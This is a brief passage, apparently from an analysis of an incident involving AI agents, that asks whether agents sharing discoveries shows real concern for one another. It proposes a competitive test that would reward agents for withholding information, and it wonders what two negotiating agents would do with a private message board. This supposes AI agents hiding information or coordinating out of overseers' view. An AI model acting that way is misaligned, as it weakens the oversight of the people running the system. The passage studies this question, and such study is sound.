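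No agent's task required another agent to fail, so the incident doesn't show what the two van negotiators would do with a private message board. A test that passed only the first hundred agents to finish would have given the agents in the incident a reason to keep their discoveries to themselves. Sharing them anyway would have been much stronger evidence that they cared about one another's success.
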